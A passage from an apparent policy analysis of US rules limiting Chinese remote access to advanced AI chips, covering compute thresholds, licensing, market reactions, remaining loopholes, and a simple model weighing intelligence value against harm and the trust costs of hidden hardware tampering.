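Running at 40 per cent of their peak, 750 H100s would take about five months to do the computation that DeepSeek used for V3. A developer could still train a model of that size below the threshold, though by late 2026 it would be far behind the best models. Splitting the work among several sites is harder. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to "linked data centers" as a group if they share resources and work as one. Chinese companies would have to spread the roughly 1 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate across more than 1,300 unlinked sites to keep each one below the threshold.

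The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Centres that already served them above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Computers that run recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. A host would have to know what its customer's programs do to use that exemption honestly, and this is much harder to check than the number of chips.

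A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if someone files monthly reports on their shipments (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Washington may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

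In theory, these requirements should help the government learn more about Chinese AI. Data centres and exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and licence applicants have to tell BIS about Chinese users it may not have known about.

But the government gets this information only if hosts apply, and many companies seem to prefer to drop their Chinese customers. Stan (2026) relays a CNBC report that chip sellers now refuse to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms (*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia itself had let cloud companies rent up to half of their GPUs to these firms. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, many intended for data centres with Chinese tenants, have gone up for sale. Nanos and colleagues add that banks have paused loans for such projects. A rule that allows renting under licence could therefore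 become close to a ban, and BIS would receive few applications to learn from.

Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them abroad, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of SemiAnalysis's work on the rule. This would make sense because a company can answer users' questions from many small sites, while a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips. Foreign hosts would then lose sight of training, the activity Washington most wants to follow. The loss is easy to exaggerate, because some hosts were never likely to help. American officials suspect one of them, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips.

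The rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let the Commerce Department regulate such use. This may be the most useful gap to leave open for visibility, if hosts must report what they see, because American agencies can inspect a building in Virginia far more easily than one in Malaysia.

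### What a government would have to compare

To choose among these policies, a government would have to estimate what its access is worth, how long it will last and how much harm the supplied capability will do. If *I* is the value of a year's information, *p* the chance that a threat succeeds in a given year, *L* the value of that success, and *d* the share of the access that disappears each year, then roughly

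value of access = (*I* + *p* × *L*) / *d*

Suppose the information is worth 2 a year, and a successful threat would be worth 40 but has only a 5 per cent chance of happening in any year. The access is then worth 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 4 in the first year. If it loses a fifth of its value each year, the total is 4 / 0.2 = 20, and if it loses half, the total is 4 / 0.5 = 8. If the capability does 12 units of harm, supply is worthwhile only when dependence fades at the slower rate. The formula overstates the value of supply, because it ignores that carrying out a threat usually ends the flow of information too.

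Nobody can put reliable numbers on these quantities for China, but the formula shows which facts matter. Information counts only if the government would not have got it otherwise. Outsiders can already estimate Cambricon's output from its accounts, so learning this from a supplier would add little. The harm includes only the capability that the rival would not have obtained from smugglers or its own factories. If smugglers replaced half the chips Washington refused to sell, denial would prevent only half the harm, and the smuggled chips would be much harder to count.

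It is easy to overestimate the chance that a threat will succeed. A government has no real leverage if it would never carry out a cutoff, but frequent cutoffs lead its customers to prepare for them. A threat can also succeed without full compliance. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) cites the political scientist David Baldwin's argument that full compliance almost never happens, and that governments should compare the results of economic pressure with what would have happened without it. The 1981 embargo on the Kama River plant, for example, caused some delays but did not stop the plant.

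The three policies differ most in the value of the information they provide. A chip seller usually learns little beyond what was ordered and delivered, so the case for selling has to rest mainly on leverage or on slowing Huawei. A host learns more and can act faster, but whether that justifies renting depends largely on whether the host has to report to the government and how much training it allows before anyone intervenes.

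A government that secretly tampers with one customer's goods also gives every other customer a reason to distrust the supplier, and perhaps the country's other exports. Cisco apparently did not know that the NSA was intercepting its routers, yet its Chinese orders still fell after the disclosure. Nvidia has even more to lose outside China. Licensed Hopper sales to China made up only about 2 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026. If the discovery of a hidden backdoor in those chips cost Nvidia about 2 per cent of its other sales, it would lose roughly as much revenue as it earns from all its licensed Hopper sales to China.

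An intelligence agency might accept that consequence in exchange for information from inside a Chinese military laboratory. But the damage could extend to allies whose cooperation the United States needs to make its controls work. Chatham House already advises American allies and other middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, because American policy is unpredictable. Proof of tampering would give them a stronger reason to buy elsewhere. Openly agreed safeguards carry less of this risk, because a customer who knows a chip has a location check can decide whether to accept it before buying.
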